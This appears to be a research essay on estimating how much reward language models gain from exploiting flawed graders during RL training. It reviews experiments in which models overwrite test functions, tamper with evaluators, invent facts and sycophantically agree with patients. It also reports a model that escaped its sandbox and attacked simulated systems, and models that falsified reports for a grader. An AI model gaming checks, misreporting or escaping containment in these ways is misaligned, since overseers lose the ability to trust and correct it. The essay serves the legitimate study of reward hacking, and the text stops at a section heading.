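Exploit attempts should be compared with sincere attempts at the same task, because models may exploit hard tasks more often. Suppose a run has 500 episodes on easy tasks, where sincere attempts pass 90% of the time, and 500 on hard tasks, where they pass 10% of the time. The model uses an exploit in 10 of the easy episodes and 100 of the hard ones, and the exploit works 90% of the time in both. Comparing all exploit episodes with all sincere ones suggests that exploits raised the whole run's pass rate by 0.040. Comparing them task by task gives the correct figure, 0.080, because exploits gained nothing on the easy tasks but raised the pass rate from 10% to 90% on the hard ones.

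Zarov and colleagues report one comparison of this kind from the Avalon-M1 run. In 24 of 66 episodes in OpenSWE, a set of software tasks, the model downloaded the project's code or the correct fix from the internet. Those episodes earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. If sincere attempts in those 24 episodes would also have averaged 0.05, the realized gap in this environment was 24/66 × 0.53, or about 0.19 per episode.

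This is only a rough estimate, because the two groups may have contained different tasks. If rewards can't be negative, the gap was at most about 0.21, which is what it would have been if sincere attempts at those tasks would have earned nothing. If sincere attempts would have averaged 0.25, the gap would have been 0.12. One such environment has little effect on the run as a whole. If all 147 environments had equal shares of the episodes and the same reward scale, a gap of 0.19 in this one would add about 0.001 to the average reward.

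Missed exploits distort the estimated reward gap more than the exploit count. Suppose that 16 attempts at a hard task include 8 successful exploits with reward 1 and 8 honest failures with reward 0, and the monitor catches half of the exploits. The missed exploits raise the average reward of the unflagged attempts to 0.33, so the gap between the average for all attempts and the average for unflagged ones is 0.17 instead of 0.50. Dividing by the 50% detection rate raises the estimate only to 0.33. If the model exploits a task in every attempt and the monitor catches them all, no unflagged attempts remain for comparison, although the gap may be largest on such tasks.

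The estimate can have the wrong sign when a model exploits only after failing. In the earlier example, a model with a sincere pass rate of 60% and an exploit that worked 90% of the time gained 0.036 over the whole run. Its unflagged attempts at hackable tasks are the ones that succeeded honestly, so they all earn 1. Its flagged attempts earn 0.9 on average, so comparing the two groups gives an estimate of −0.004.

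To avoid this, the developer can have the same version of the model attempt the tasks again with the exploit blocked, then compare the average reward across all attempts with and without the block. In this example, the pass rate on hackable tasks would fall from 96% to 60%, a difference of 0.36. Those tasks supply a tenth of the episodes, so the correct gap across all episodes is 0.036.

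## Training runs with a known loophole

Blocking an exploit at one point in training shows how much reward it earns at that point. To measure its effect over a whole run, researchers can train the same model twice, once with a known loophole in the grader and once with the loophole closed. The tasks, training algorithm and number of steps stay the same. The second run records what the model earns when it can't use the exploit, which the earlier methods don't record.

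The difference in training reward between the two runs is an estimate of the realized gap. The exploit rate shows whether exploits could account for that difference. Testing both models with the loophole closed shows whether the first model lost some of its ability by exploiting. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct measurement, but it only covers loopholes the researchers already know about, usually in an environment where every task has one.

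### Overwriting the test function

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, did such a pair of runs on problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practice for job interviews. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, and had it answer without reasoning first. Each prompt includes the name of the function that will evaluate the solution, `run_tests()`. If the model defines its own `run_tests()` in its answer, that function replaces the real one, though no prompt includes a hint to do this.

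The trained models used the loophole by writing test functions that did nothing, printed results without checking them, or contained wrong expected answers that matched the model's own wrong solution. Wong and colleagues counted an answer as an exploit only if it passed the model's tests and failed the real ones. Under this definition, the exploit rate is the share of episodes with an unearned pass, so it equals the upper bound uP on the realized gap.

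Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. Each training step used 256 answers, 16 for each of 16 problems, so at the initial rate an attempt would appear about once every four steps, or roughly 20 times in the first 80 to 100 steps. By then, exploits outnumbered correct solutions in every run.

After 200 steps, the researchers gave the models new problems and changed the function's name, in case a model had only memorized `run_tests()`. The model trained with the loophole exploited it in 79% of its answers. In another 14%, it replaced the test function even though its solution was correct. The model trained without the loophole had an exploit rate of about zero.

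At least 93% of the first model's answers therefore passed. Calculating the gap also requires the pass rate of honest answers. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a follow-up by the same researchers with ten runs per condition, reports a rate of about 20% at the start of training and about 35% when exploits took over. The reward was 3 for passing the tests plus 0.5 for code that compiles. When exploits took over, an honest attempt therefore earned about 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 on average, while a successful exploit earned 3.5.

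| Comparison | Pass rate with exploits | Honest pass rate | Gap in passes | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exploiting, when exploits took over | 100% | 35% | 0.65 | 1.95 |
| End of training, against a separate honest model | 93% | 35% | 0.58 | 1.74 |
| End of training, against the same solutions under the real tests | 93% | 14% | 0.79 | 2.37 |

The last two rows differ because exploiting made the model less able to solve problems, or at least less likely to try. Only 14% of its answers combined a replaced test function with a correct solution, and in some runs these became rarer toward the end as exploits without a correct solution took their place. The 0.79 includes this drop in correct solutions, while the 0.58 compares the model with one that kept solving problems.

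The 0.58 is rough, because it combines two versions of the environment and two sets of problems. The model without the loophole kept training after exploits took over in the other run, so its pass rate may have ended above 35%. The figure also describes only the end of training. If the gap was near zero until step 80 to 100 and 0.58 from then on, it averaged between 0.29 and 0.35 over all 200 steps.

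The no-loophole run may not be the best honest counterpart either. Wong and colleagues also trained models with the loophole open and a perfect monitor, which either penalized exploits or removed them from the updates. These models solved more problems than the one trained without the loophole. The researchers found this surprising and don't know the reason. They suggest that the no-loophole model may also have written useless test functions, which would be hard to find because they could have any name.

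Exploitation was much less common on easier problems. In the follow-up, all of the unmonitored runs on the standard problems ended in exploitation. On an easier set, where the model started with a pass rate of 49%, only 60% of runs did, and exploits took over about 70 steps later on average. At the start of training, always exploiting would have added 0.80 passes per episode on the standard problems and 0.51 on the easier ones. In four of the ten runs on easier problems, the model missed most or all of that 0.51. Continuing these runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the model probably wasn't just slower to find the loophole.

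A model that learns to exploit can lose almost all of its ability to solve problems honestly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained models in a LeetCode environment where they could tamper with the evaluator. Phi-4-mini reached an exploit rate of 99.9% and Llama-3.2-3B reached 78.9%. Without the access that let them tamper, they solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, respectively. Compared with what Phi-4-mini could still solve honestly, nearly all of its reward came from exploits. But training had caused that ability to collapse, so the gap would be smaller in a comparison with a separately trained honest model.

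### Loopholes in how a score is weighted

Some loopholes still require the model to do the task. In one of the follow-up's environments, Qwen3-4B writes one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward adds scores for detail, correctness and quality, each between 0 and 1, and the loophole is that it counts detail twice. Detail is the number of factual claims divided by 15, capped at 1. Correctness is the share of claims that a Wikipedia article supports, and quality is another model's rating. The reward also includes a small deduction for very simple prose.

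The model responded by inventing facts. It padded its biographies with exact dates, institutions and award years, many of them wrong.

| Model | Detail | Correctness | Quality | Reward with detail counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 1.26 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 | about 1.77 |
| Trained with the loophole | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 2.42 |
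| Trained with the loophole and the best monitor | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.64 |

The 1.77 is calculated from the three scores and ignores the small deduction. The loophole therefore added about 0.65 per biography, on a scale up to 4. This probably overstates the gap, because the model in the second row trained with detail counted only once. A sincere model trained with the doubled weight would have had a stronger incentive to add true facts.

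True performance is also harder to define here than in programming. With detail counted once, as intended, the model that invented facts still scored 1.46, while the model trained without the loophole scored about 1.40. A developer who relied on that total would conclude that the loophole had done no harm, even though 11% of the first model's claims were supported, compared with 49% of the second's.

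Fifteen true claims would have earned more reward than invented ones, with the full score for detail and a much higher score for correctness. But inventing a date may be easier for a small model than learning the right one.

The exploit earns even less in the same paper's medical environment. Patients sometimes suggest a wrong diagnosis, and the model earns 1.0 for the right answer but 0.5 for wrongly agreeing with the patient. Qwen3-4B still learned to agree more often. The best monitor cut the exploit rate by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a run without the loophole. If honest answers in those extra cases would all have earned nothing, the exploits added an average of about 0.12 reward per episode. But agreeing lost the model 0.5 wherever it could have given the right answer, so the actual gain could even be negative.

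### Two scores for every attempt

In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment with editable tests, Khalifa and colleagues score each attempt twice, so they can tell earned passes from unearned ones without a second run. The proxy reward comes from the test file, which the model can change. The true reward checks the model's expression against the original numbers and target, and is not used in training. An attempt that gets the proxy reward but not the true reward counts as an exploit, so here too the exploit rate equals uP.

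Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning, each with the same loophole available. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit it. The other six got better at the arithmetic and did not tamper with the tests. The loophole would have let any of them pass every problem, but their realized gap was close to zero.

Some models that had resisted the loophole began to exploit it after the researchers trained them to imitate 15,599 solutions by o4-mini. All of the solutions had passed the proxy test, but about 1.2% (fewer than 200) cheated. The models still started reinforcement learning with an exploit rate near zero, but exploits emerged within about 100 steps. The rate peaked between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, stayed below 20% in two smaller models, and stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B.

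The researchers then fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained cheating. Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploit rate of about 80% at shares of 5%, 10% and 20%. Qwen2.5-3B's rate leveled off at about 19% at the 5% share and around 50% at the larger shares. The realized gap in one model is therefore a poor predictor of the gap in another, even in the same environment.

The examples also affected which exploit the model learned. After imitating o4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test to return "True". Qwen2.5-3B, which discovered its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. In a final test that always picked each model's most likely next word, the exploit rate was 96.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, so their realized gaps were at most 0.96 and 0.61.

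### Loopholes that models barely used

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a failed attempt to produce exploits. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed grader, and scored the same answers with a secure grader. The problem descriptions even contained hints from which a model could, in principle, work out the exploit.

EleutherAI tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the difference between the flawed and secure graders' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. That difference still overstated the effect of exploits, because many of the differences came from genuine attempts that had bugs but that the flawed grader accepted.

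In the LeetCode experiment, by contrast, a smaller model from the same family learned to exploit in every run. A plausible explanation for the difference is that every LeetCode problem had the same loophole, so a trick learned on one problem worked on all the others. With 26 kinds of exploit, most of what a model learned from one success would be useless on the next problem, unless it picked up a general habit of looking for flaws.

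EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't easily pick up the habit of using exploits. It had several models imitate 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

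Weak tests can also have little effect on what a model learns. In another set of paired runs, Zhang compared original and stricter tests for the same short Python tasks, taken from the public collection MBPP. Zhang had specified in advance that training with the weak original tests should lower scores on new tasks by less than 1.5 points. The measured drop was 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75.

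Training raised performance on new MBPP tasks by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so a loss at that limit of 0.75 points would be at least a quarter of the gain. The experiment rules out a large absolute loss, but a model that learned more would give a stronger test.

In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was wrong, so the update reinforced only wrong code. Even so, wrong programs still had not become a larger share of the rewarded ones when Zhang continued training to 800 steps, an extension that was also planned in advance. A bug that gets a program past the weak tests for one task is unlikely to help with the next, whereas replacing `run_tests()` helps with every task.

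Zhang's experiment also shows how paired runs can be misread. The 8.37 points of extra reward are the difference between the two runs' rewards, but the runs used different tests. To estimate the gap, the honest model's answers should be scored with the weak tests too. The LeetCode comparison doesn't have this problem, because a model that never replaces the test function earns the same reward whether the loophole is open or closed.

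### Production environments

The researchers in these experiments designed most of the loopholes or chose small public tasks. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, instead used environments from the company's own training. Its abstract, as reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, describes the environments as "a selection of real Anthropic production coding environments". The model learned to exploit them, and in unrelated tests afterwards it also attempted sabotage and pretended to share its developers' aims.

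The researchers told the model about the exploits, which included the early exit and the object that counts as equal to anything. In one version of the experiment, they described the exploits in the prompt. In another, they first trained the model on invented papers and blog posts that explained how such exploits work. These documents made up 1% of the training text, and the rest was ordinary pretraining material.

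A model that is told about the loophole does not have to search for it, as it would early in an ordinary run. The extra reward it could earn by exploiting the loophole is therefore larger from the first step, though it may still not use what it knows.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tested how much it matters where a model's knowledge of the exploits comes from. They repeated the experiment with four open models, two from Olmo 3 and two from GPT-OSS. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to use them under most training settings, even though the prompt also told them not to use them.

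Knowledge from invented documents had less consistent effects. Both Olmo models learned to exploit after reading them, but neither GPT-OSS model did, even though the documents had taught them the exploits. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, all four models again learned to exploit.

Golechha and colleagues got more consistent exploitation after switching to harder problems, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5% of the time. Passing the tests was worth 4 points and using the right format 1. A model as capable as Sonnet 4.5 would earn about 1.2 points per attempt by working honestly and 5 by exploiting the loophole, a difference of 3.8. Few ordinary training tasks leave so little reward for honest work, since a model learns little from tasks it almost never solves.

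It may be more realistic than it seems for a model to know the exploits before the run starts. Golechha and colleagues point out that descriptions of reward hacking could easily enter pretraining data, and may have already. A model trained on such descriptions could start with a higher exploit rate than the 0.09% that Wong and colleagues measured, and reach widespread exploitation sooner.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company has since trained a much larger model, from its Opus class, in this way on 80 real environments. For each environment, either monitoring had detected a model exploiting it in a real run, or a quality review had found it hackable. Anthropic wanted to see what a model would be like without the company's efforts to find and repair such flaws.

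The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, strongly pursued high scores and would cause harm to get them. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its isolated environment and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before this training did nothing as severe. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of exploits from the effect of further training. Separating them would require a matching run on repaired versions of the same 80 environments. Still, the change is large enough to give developers a reason to measure how much reward exploits earn in their ordinary runs. Anthropic also found that adding environments meant to train good behavior could substantially reduce both the exploits and the pursuit of reward.

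### From selected environments to an ordinary run

A gap measured in Hacker-Opus's training would be much larger than in an ordinary run, because every environment was hackable. Anthropic reports flagging over 10% of the environments in its production mix during a spring 2026 review, for reasons that included broken tasks and faulty configuration as well as reward hacking.

In the earlier example, exploiting after a failure gained 0.36 per episode in hackable environments, but those environments supplied a tenth of the run's episodes, so the gain averaged 0.036 over the whole run. If all 80 environments were like the hackable ones in that example, the gap for the whole run would be 0.36. If only half of the environments that Anthropic flagged were hackable, the gap in an ordinary run would be about 0.018. Flaws that nobody flagged would raise that figure. Anthropic acknowledges that it missed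 some, and that human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed its monitors' warnings.

The gap within each environment was probably larger too. Some of the 80 environments qualified because a model had already found and used an exploit there. Anthropic is less likely to have noticed a flaw that is very hard to find or that earns little, so the selection favors exploits with a high success rate.

Unlike a model in an ordinary run, Hacker-Opus also did not have to distinguish hackable environments from sound ones, so a general tendency to look for flaws could raise its reward in every environment it trained on.

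Likewise, if only one LeetCode problem in ten had the loophole, the gap would shrink from 0.58 to 0.058, provided the model still learned the exploit. It would have far fewer chances to learn it, because at the initial rate of 0.09% it would attempt the exploit about once every 43 steps instead of every four, or about five times in a run of 200 steps.

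## How large a gap has to be to change what a model learns

A model may not learn an exploit from only five attempts, however much reward each one earns. A reward gap changes what a model learns only if the training run is long enough. The length needed depends on the size of the gap, how often the model exploits at the start, and the update rule.

### How a rare exploit grows

Suppose a model in an environment can only exploit the grader or make a sincere attempt. It exploits with probability x, and an exploit earns Δ more reward on average than a sincere attempt. A single adjustable number, the log-odds ln(x/(1 − x)), controls the choice. It is 0 when x is 50% and becomes more negative as exploits get rarer.

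The average reward is that of a sincere attempt plus xΔ. Raising the log-odds by a small amount raises x by x(1 − x) times that amount, so the slope of the average reward is x(1 − x)Δ. A plain policy-gradient algorithm changes the log-odds in proportion to this slope, with a learning rate η:

change in log-odds per step = ηx(1 − x)Δ

For a rare exploit, x(1 − x) is close to x. The push toward the exploit is weak because the model rarely uses it, which gives training little to reinforce. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post on how a model's starting point affects its training, gives the same rule for any number of behaviors. The update to each behavior depends on how far it scores above average and how often the model produces it.

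Converting a change in log-odds into a change in x brings in x(1 − x) a second time. While x is small, it therefore grows by about ηΔx² per step. Starting from a probability x₀, after t steps:

1/x = 1/x₀ − ηΔt

The right-hand side reaches zero at t = 1/(ηΔx₀), which is roughly when the exploit's probability rises sharply. The approximation fails once x is no longer small, but if x₀ is 0.1%, x reaches 50% in the exact equation only about 1% later than this time. Halving either the gap or the starting probability doubles the time.

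A developer would see very little for most of that wait, because an exploit that starts at 0.1% takes half of the wait to reach 0.2% and nine-tenths of it to reach 1%.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which shortens the time a model takes to learn an exploit. When one exploit succeeds and the other 15 attempts in the group fail, the division makes the reinforcement about four times as strong. Halving the exploit's starting probability still doubles the learning time, as long as a group rarely contains more than one exploit.

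### When rarity matters less

Under other update rules, a rare exploit grows much faster. In the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, x itself changes by ηx(1 − x)Δ per step. The log-odds then rise by ηΔ per step however rare the exploit is, and x reaches 50% after about ln(1/x₀)/(ηΔ) steps. Halving the gap still doubles the number of steps, but halving the starting probability adds only ln(2)/(ηΔ) steps. The natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how sensitive the policy is to each parameter, produces this kind of growth in the two-behavior model.

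*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an equation that holds for both rules, known in evolutionary biology as the Price equation. Each answer has a weight, the factor by which an update multiplies its probability. If a trait can be determined from the answer alone, the change in how common it is equals the covariance between the weight and the trait. For exploits, this covariance is x(1 − x) times the difference between the average weights of exploits and sincere attempts. That difference is ηΔ under the replicator equation but only about ηx(1 − x)Δ under the plain gradient. So even when the Price equation holds exactly, it doesn't by itself predict how long an exploit will take to spread.

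The LeetCode runs by Wong, Engels and Nanda give a rough sense of scale. At the start, exploits made up 0.09% of answers, and always exploiting would have added 0.80 passes per episode. Exploits took over after about 90 steps. In the table, each rule is fitted to that one result, and then the gap or the starting rate is changed.

| Gap | Starting exploit rate | Wait under the plain gradient | Wait under the replicator equation |
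|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.09% | 90 steps | 90 steps |
| 0.40 | 0.09% | 180 steps | 180 steps |
| 0.80 | 0.045% | 180 steps | 99 steps |
| 0.80 | 0.009% | 900 steps | 120 steps |
| 0.036 | 0.09% | 2,000 steps | 2,000 steps |

There is therefore no fixed size above which a gap matters. The average gap of 0.036 from the earlier worked example would do little in a run of 200 steps, but could change a model completely in a run of several thousand. With a rarer exploit, the gap's effect depends heavily on the update rule. Training a large network probably follows neither rule exactly, because the optimizer rescales the gradients and the network's behaviors share parameters.

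The follow-up experiments crudely test the effect of the gap. On easier LeetCode problems, always exploiting would at first have added 0.51 passes instead of 0.80. If the starting exploit rate was the same, both rules predict that exploits take over about 50 steps later. In the runs where exploits did take over, the actual delay was reasonably close, at about 70 steps. But both rules also predict that exploits take over in every run, and in four of the ten they mostly didn't, even after 800 steps.

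Some of the model's assumptions could explain this failure. It holds the gap constant, while a real model gets better at honest work during training, so the gap may shrink before the exploit takes off. It also treats training as a smooth average, but an exploit with a probability of one in 10 million per episode has about a 90% chance of never occurring in a run of a million episodes. Geodesic simulated updates from small samples and found that runs with identical starting points could end with very different behavior, depending on what the model being trained tried early on.

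The two-behavior model also leaves out incompetent attempts. Geodesic includes them in an example where sincere work earns 0.8, an exploit earns 1, and anything else earns 0. At the start, nearly every attempt earns 0, so sincere work and exploits both score far above average. Under the plain gradient, the ratio of exploits to sincere work rises only if exploits are at least 80% as common as sincere work. A model that rarely exploits therefore first learns to do the task properly. Once it does so nearly every time, sincere work earns no more than the average reward, while an exploit still earns 0.2 more. With enough further training, the model switches to exploiting.

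### One trick or a general habit

In a run with many environments, the same average gap can favor different behaviors. In the earlier worked example, the hackable tenth of the episodes produces an average gap of 0.036. If all those episodes come from one environment, a trick that works only there earns all of that extra reward, and a general habit of looking for flaws earns no more.

Suppose the hackable episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, each with a different flaw. A trick that works in only one of them adds just 0.00036 to the run's average reward, while a general habit that works in all of them could still add 0.036. If both are equally common at the start, the habit becomes common in a hundredth of the time under either rule.

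A general habit of looking for flaws can also lower reward in environments that have none. If it lowers reward by 0.04 in the other 90% of episodes, that cancels the entire gain. A local trick avoids this because the model doesn't use it elsewhere.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why traits become more or less common in training. The framework quantifies the separate training pressures on a trait. The researchers verified it empirically in several reinforcement learning pipelines.

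The hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely comes from an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*. In each environment, a model can either reason about reward or use task-specific skills. Both approaches improve with practice, and what the model learns in one environment partly transfers to similar ones. Adding environments therefore gives more practice to skills that transfer well. If reasoning about reward improves scores on average and transfers at least as well as the task-specific skills, it becomes dominant once there are enough varied environments. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more environments are needed, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

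The result depends on those two conditions, and the post calls some of its other assumptions unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task does not help the model when it also reasons about reward. One reply objects that thinking about reward has a downside, so training shouldn't favor it if it only works on top of skills the model needs anyway. Another suggests that narrower motives might make the best strategy for each environment easier to find.

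The evidence on exploits is mixed. Variety seems to have held back local tricks in EleutherAI's experiment. Its 26 kinds of exploit should also have given a general habit of looking for flaws a large advantage, but no such habit developed. The habit may have been too rare at the start to become common before the runs ended, or it may not have transferred well between the problems. A direct test would compare runs that differ only in how varied their environments are.

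A model can also learn different habits for different environments. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* calls this a conditional policy in its discussion of training that alternates between objectives. Whether a model learns one depends on how easily it can tell the environments apart and how much pressure there is to reuse the same internal mechanisms.

### A measured shift toward the grader

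Researchers can change a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards to test whether the model tries to satisfy the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied this test at several points in one training run of OpenAI's o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

For each checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in the run, they trained two copies on invented documents such as academic papers and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and compared how often they used comprehensions:

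grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions and the user wants loops − rate when the grader wants loops and the user wants comprehensions

This gap is a difference in behavior, not reward. If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A general tendency to use comprehensions would affect both copies and cancel out. It also matters that the grader's preference conflicts with what users want, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it and follow it to please them.

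In tests of three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The researchers also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU regulation. When they compared these other authorities with each other, the gaps stayed fairly flat and close to zero. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

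The shift also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete the task. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. In these tests, the late checkpoint's behavior depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, while the early checkpoint's depended on it only a little.

A late checkpoint showed the same tendency without any invented documents. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

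Højmark and colleagues also measured two open models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit graders. One, based on GPT-OSS-120B, had an average grader gap on comprehensions of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, had learned the exploits less thoroughly, and its gap changed much less. This suggests that learning to exploit can make a model more responsive to graders in general, at least when the training is meant to teach the exploits.

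The o3 result is weaker evidence about the reward gap, because the researchers didn't relate the shift to how much reward exploits had earned in that run. Guessing what a grader wants can also raise scores on sound tasks, for example by helping a model meet unstated requirements. To isolate the effect of exploits, a developer could make the same measurement in two matched runs, one with repaired graders. If the grader gap grew equally in both, exploits would not be the cause.

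The effect may also depend on the model or its training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that every run produces a similar shift, though one negative result on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 finding.

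### Whether the gap selects acts or motives

A grader scores what a model does, and different motives can lead to the same action. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of models that exploit without seeking reward, or the reverse. A game-playing agent that steers its boat in circles to collect points is exploiting the score, although it has no concept of a grader. A language model that considers hardcoding the tests, then decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without exploiting anything. A developer who counted exploits would therefore flag only the game-playing agent.

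A habit can spread even when the grader is accurate. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint that was right a fixed share of the time. With four options, a model that cannot do the sum guesses correctly 25% of the time, so it earns more by following a hint that is right half the time. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The grader did not reward agreement with the hint itself, but agreeing often gave the correct answer.

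The same could happen with motives. Geodesic simulated a model with an aligned motive and a misaligned one that behave identically in training but differently elsewhere, plus a third routine that usually fails. Because the two motives earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common increases its lead as training removes the third routine. Behavior during training doesn't show which motive dominates. This can happen without any reward gap, so a gap near zero does not guarantee that the model's motive is aligned.

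The effect can also work in favor of sincere motives. When no exploit is available, a model that wants to do the task earns as much reward as an equally capable model that wants reward, so training reinforces both motives equally. In the worked example, 90% of episodes have no exploit, so Carlsmith's argument that training favors schemers applies only to the other 10%, unless thinking about reward also helps on tasks without exploits.

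This reply is stronger when sincere motives start out more common. Suppose the sincere motive earns an average reward of 0.600, reward-seeking earns 0.636, and an ineffective routine earns nothing. Under the plain gradient, when the model's average reward is 0.30, reward-seeking gains ground only if it is at least 89% as common as the sincere motive. When the average reaches 0.59, it needs to be only 22% as common. Being more common therefore protects the sincere motive mainly while the model is still learning the tasks. Under the replicator equation, reward-seeking gains ground from the first step, however rare it is.

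The reward can also only affect motives that the model has tried. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should therefore pay attention to which motives a model explores.

Developers can also try to let a model with sincere motives earn the reward from exploits. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, so that an exploit counts as following instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that this can help a model with aligned motives earn close to the maximum reward. It also treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that would lead a model to earn the maximum reward, so even strong selection for reward need not produce reward-seeking.

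It is hard to check whether such a change of motive has worked. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that inoculation prompting might still reinforce reward-seeking, but tie it to features of the environments where developers use the prompt. The model would then show no sign of reward-seeking until it encountered similar conditions.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026) give more direct evidence in *Beneficial Trait RL* that training can strengthen good behavior. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps on scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. The model improved on alignment tests outside its training domains and became more resistant to prompts that pushed it to adopt a harmful persona. The same approach had much weaker effects on other models, possibly because the training data was not good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve.

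## What cheating by finished models says about training

Alignment training of this kind makes it harder to learn about the reward gap from a finished model. Most published exploit rates come from evaluators who give a released model a set of tasks and count the runs in which it cheats. By then the model has finished all its training, including any that discouraged cheating.

A finished model's cheating rate on a test doesn't measure the available gap or the realized gap, because both depend on the graders in the training environments, which outside evaluators rarely see. A test usually has different tasks from training, and the model earns no reward for its score.

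How often a model cheats also depends on the situation it works in. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the agents knew that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Even agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a cheat, so the increase came from what they had just read rather than from a change in their training.

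### METR's 2025 tests of o3

Early figures for OpenAI's o3 varied just as much between two sets of tasks. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the model cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, though METR may have missed some cases. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

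On RE-Bench, the model could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests this made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of bypassing it. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software that connected the model to its tools was different. METR did not separate these explanations, but none of them involves a difference in training, because the same model produced both rates.

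A visible grader matters during training too. When Zeng and colleagues attacked terminal environments, exploits were considerably more successful with access to the grader's code. A developer could therefore use a comparison like METR's to decide which environments to check first, but not to work out how much reward exploits had earned.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes honest passes impossible by giving each coding task tests that contradict its description. The median task with a wrong expected answer works the same way. A model can pass only by writing code that violates the description, for example by treating the tested input as a special case.

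*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four recent models on ImpossibleBench: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The models exploited 78–100% of the impossible tasks.

If tasks like these appeared in training, the exploit rate on them would equal the gap, because every pass would come from an exploit and an honest attempt would get no reward. ImpossibleBench can suggest how often a model would exploit such tasks, but not how many training tasks are faulty.

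The same four models almost never cheated on *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of ordinary programming problems by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, where an agent can easily hardcode the test cases or edit the test files. The benchmark checks for exploits using held-out tests, models that act as judges, and a check for edited files. Roth and colleagues found exploit rates of at most 2% in 100 attempts per model. A model that exploits only when it can't pass honestly would show this pattern, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

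### Planted exploits

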